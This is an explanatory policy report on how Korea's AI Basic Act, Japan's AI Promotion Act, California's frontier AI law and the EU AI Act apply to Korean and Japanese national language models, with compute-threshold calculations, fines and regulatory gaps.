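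Japan set up its own AI Safety Institute in February 2024. *マルチターン自動レッドチーミングとAISI国際ネットワーク* (瀬光, 2025) describes the institute's joint tests with other countries' institutes and its work on software that automatically attacks a model over several messages. The institute's guide to such attacks, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド（第1.10版）概要* (AISI Japan, 2025), explains how to plan them, carry them out and fix the problems they reveal. NTT or Fujitsu could use the guide to test their models, but it would not help a hospital judge whether tsuzumi 2 or Takane is safer.

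## What Korean and Japanese law requires

Korean law did not require LG or SK Telecom to have their models tested for safety before releasing them. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets strict safety duties for very large models, but no Korean model comes near the size at which those duties apply. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets no such duties for models of any size.

### What Korea's act covers

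Most of the articles in the AI Basic Act concern support for the industry. Kim Kyeong-man, the science ministry's head of AI policy, put the share at more than 80 percent, ZDNet Korea reported. The rest place duties on developers of very large models, companies that use AI in sensitive fields, and companies that offer generative AI to the public.

The duties for generative AI are the mildest, and the ones that affect the conglomerates now. Eichen writes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a company offering a chatbot must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and must label what the AI produces. SK Telecom has these duties for its assistant A., but if a startup sells a chatbot built on LG's K-EXAONE, the startup rather than LG has them.

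The act does not apply to defence and national security, and the president's AI council wants a separate law for them (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The versions of A.X K1 that SK Telecom made for the armed forces are therefore probably exempt.

### The duties for the largest models

The threshold is in the decree that implements the act. Eichen lists three conditions, and a model has to meet all of them:

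- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- It represents the state of the art.
- It could have widespread and serious effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives the same three.

경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* says the purpose is to prevent serious harm from an advanced AI that escapes human control. The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce its risks and update the assessment every quarter. The assessors must be independent of the development and sales teams. The developer must also monitor for safety incidents and report any to the ministry within 24 hours, with a follow-up within seven days and a final report within 15.

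These duties resemble parts of an American frontier safety framework. But Eichen describes no level of danger at which the developer must stop, and no duty to publish the assessment. The developer has three months to send its documents to the ministry after determining that the rules apply, so the weights could already be public when the ministry receives them.

### How far below the threshold the national models are

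The usual rule of thumb for training compute gives these distances:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below Korea's 10^26 | Times below the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE, first version | 1.52 × 10^24 | 66 | 6.6 |
| A.X K1, as budgeted | 2.55 × 10^24 | 39 | 3.9 |
| A.X K2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 62 | 6.2 |
| tsuzumi 2, minimum estimate | 1.7 × 10^24 | 58 | 5.8 |

At 5 × 10^14 operations a second per Nvidia B200, a contest team with its 1,000 state-funded chips would need

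10^26 / (1,000 × 5 × 10^14) = 2 × 10^8 seconds, or about 6.3 years.

Even with all three teams' chips, one team would need more than two years to train a model with enough computation to fall under Korea's strictest rules for models. A round of the contest lasts about six months, so those rules cannot apply to anything the contest produces.

In January the ministry said that no model anywhere met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That is hard to believe if compute is the only criterion. In 2024, xAI had a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that could perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days at the same speed per chip. The ministry may have relied on the other two conditions, or on the fact that American labs rarely publish their training compute.

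### Whether the next models could cross it

Korea's frontier programme is to have 10,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, and Noetra about 27,500. The table shows how long a single training run would take each of them if it used every chip.

| Project | At the B200's speed | If a Rubin chip is three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's frontier programme | 231 days | 77 days |
| Noetra | 84 days | 28 days |

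Both could therefore cross the threshold, but a language model built like LG's would run out of text first. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 37 billion active parameters, so its pre-training would reach 10^26 only after

10^26 / (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^14 tokens.

That is 450 trillion tokens, about 41 times what LG used for the first K-EXAONE. A developer would more likely reach the compute threshold by using many more active parameters, a lot of video, or very long reinforcement learning. Noetra plans to train on video, so it is more likely than LG to reach it.

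A Korean developer that crossed the threshold might still argue that its model is not state of the art, since the government aims only to roughly match China's best. Noetra would face no threshold in Japan. However, Eichen notes that the Korean act covers foreign companies whose AI may affect users in Korea, so a Japanese national model could be subject to safety rules in Korea but not in Japan.

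### High-impact uses

Other duties depend on what a company uses AI for, regardless of the model's size. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including energy, health care, nuclear facilities, hiring and loan decisions, transport, and the assessment of schoolchildren. A system in one of these areas counts as high-impact if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

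The company then needs a risk management plan, a way to explain results, protection for users and human supervision, and must keep records for five years. Eichen adds that a company that builds a general foundation model into a high-impact system takes on a developer's duties. If a bank used K-EXAONE 2.0 to decide on loans, the bank would have to do most of the compliance work.

Whether the rules apply depends largely on whether a person makes the final decision. The ministry told 경향신문 that a hiring system falls outside the rules if it only recommends candidates and the personnel department decides. The only example it gave of a system that might qualify was a car that drives itself without a human ready to take over. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo warns that recording a person as the decision-maker is a poor defence if staff simply copy the AI's ranking (이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*).

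In November another lawyer, Kang Ji-won, pointed out a gap in the law, ZDNet Korea reported. A bank that assesses loans with AI it built and runs itself could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the act. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them. Kang did not claim that the argument would succeed, but asked for clearer wording to rule it out.

Companies must classify their own systems and may ask the ministry to confirm the result. Only about ten had asked by September 2026, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). The ministry is revising its guidelines and aims to finish in January 2027.

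### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won ($20,300), roughly the cost of renting a contest team's 1,000 GPUs for three hours. The Korea Herald reports that the ministry will fine only companies that ignore an order to correct a violation.

The ministry will also generally impose no fines and open no investigations until at least January 2027. The International Trade Administration mentions exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Lee Keun-woo stresses that companies already have to comply, because the ministry has suspended only the penalties.

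The ministry's goodwill probably matters far more to LG and SK Telecom than the fine, because the same ministry supplies their GPUs. But supplying the GPUs also gives the regulator a stake in the models' success. In September, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon responded to calls for a slower pace by saying that Korea was in no position to slow development, Seoul Shinmun reported.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

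Japan's parliament passed its AI act on 28 May 2025. *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the English text from Japanese Law Translation, has 28 articles and sets no compute threshold, bans no uses and imposes no fines. One of the act's stated aims is to keep the ability to research and develop AI in Japan, which fits the government's later decision to fund Noetra.

Under Article 7 of Japan's AI Promotion Act, companies that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to study cases in which AI harmed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the government could also publish the name of a company that fails in its duties. Article 16 doesn't mention this explicitly, but it allows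 "other necessary measures".

Japan's Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters (2025), a body of ministers under the prime minister, adopted the guidelines on 19 December. The communications and economy ministries publish their own *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), which has a section on advanced AI systems based on the Hiroshima Process. Companies face no fines for ignoring these guidelines, but ordinary laws on privacy, copyright and product liability still apply.

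Cooperation works reasonably well with companies like NTT and Fujitsu, which depend on government customers, but it gives the government little power over a company that stops filing Hiroshima reports, as SoftBank seems to have done. Noetra depends on state funding, so the government could require safety tests in its contract without changing any law.

### California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets the same training-compute threshold as Korea, 10^26 operations. As enacted, its fullest duties apply to developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of such models. American labs therefore have to publish documents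 that a Korean developer would only have to give to the ministry.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. According to The Asia Business Daily, Korea took its threshold from an American national security memorandum. Developers of models above the EU threshold must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

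| Jurisdiction | Compute threshold | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine for model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 10^26, plus two other conditions | 24 hours | 30 million won |
| California | 10^26 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| European Union | 10^25 | Without undue delay | 3 percent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
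| Japan | None | None | None |

Korean civic groups call the 30 million won fine too weak and compare it with European fines of 7 percent of turnover, Segye Ilbo reported. The 7 percent fines are for banned uses of AI. The EU's limit for model developers is lower, but a company LG's size would still risk a far larger fine in Europe than in Korea.

A contest team's 1,000 GPUs would take less than eight months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. European law applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, so it may well cover a Korean national model before Korea's own rules do.

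### Enlarged models and copied abilities

LG built K-EXAONE 2.0 by enlarging the first K-EXAONE, so its training compute depends on whether the count includes the earlier model. Suppose LG makes its January 2027 contest entry by training the same weights further. If all its state-funded chips had run without a break, at the speed assumed above, the total would be at most

1.5 (first model) + 6.0 (768 chips for six months) + 6.5 (1,000 chips for five months) = 14 × 10^24 FLOP.

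The combined compute of all the stages would be above the European threshold but only one-seventh of the Korean one. Each stage alone is below both. If a law counted only the latest stage, a developer could build a very large model in steps and never reach the limit. California's act explicitly includes earlier training of the same model. Korea's threshold is for "cumulative" compute, which suggests that it also counts earlier training.

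A model trained on a stronger model's answers is harder for any threshold to catch. Take a student with 30 billion active parameters that learns from 2 trillion tokens written by a teacher with 100 billion:

- training the student: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP
- writing the answers, at two operations per active parameter per token: 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

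The total is about 130 times below Korea's threshold and 13 times below Europe's, even though the European act counts the computation used to generate synthetic data. The teacher may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The student can come close to the teacher's performance on the tasks the answers cover, and if those include finding software flaws, it could be dangerous at a tiny fraction of the compute. Korea has a rule for companies that substantially modify another company's model, for example by retraining a third of its parameters, but the student contains none of the teacher's weights.

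Korean companies object that a high-compute model is not necessarily dangerous. The ministry told ZDNet Korea that the threshold is one tool for judging risk, not an absolute test. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls compute thresholds blunt and proposes judging AI by its performance. According to ZDNet Korea, Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, argued that nobody can measure cumulative compute for a whole AI system and that the rule should apply to single models.

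A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, but can't test the model's abilities until later. Compute is therefore useful for deciding when to begin testing early, though a low figure is a poor reason to skip testing. Korea's decree lets developers skip it, because a model trained with less than 10^26 floating-point operations escapes the safety duties even if it meets the other two conditions. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below its threshold if the model is as capable as those above it.

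Korea may add a similar power. In August the opposition lawmaker Kim Sung-won proposed letting the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). In November the president's AI council decided that rules for companies should mostly clarify existing duties instead of adding new ones, except where misuse endangers lives or basic rights and existing law can't handle it. Kim's proposal would probably have to fall under that exception.
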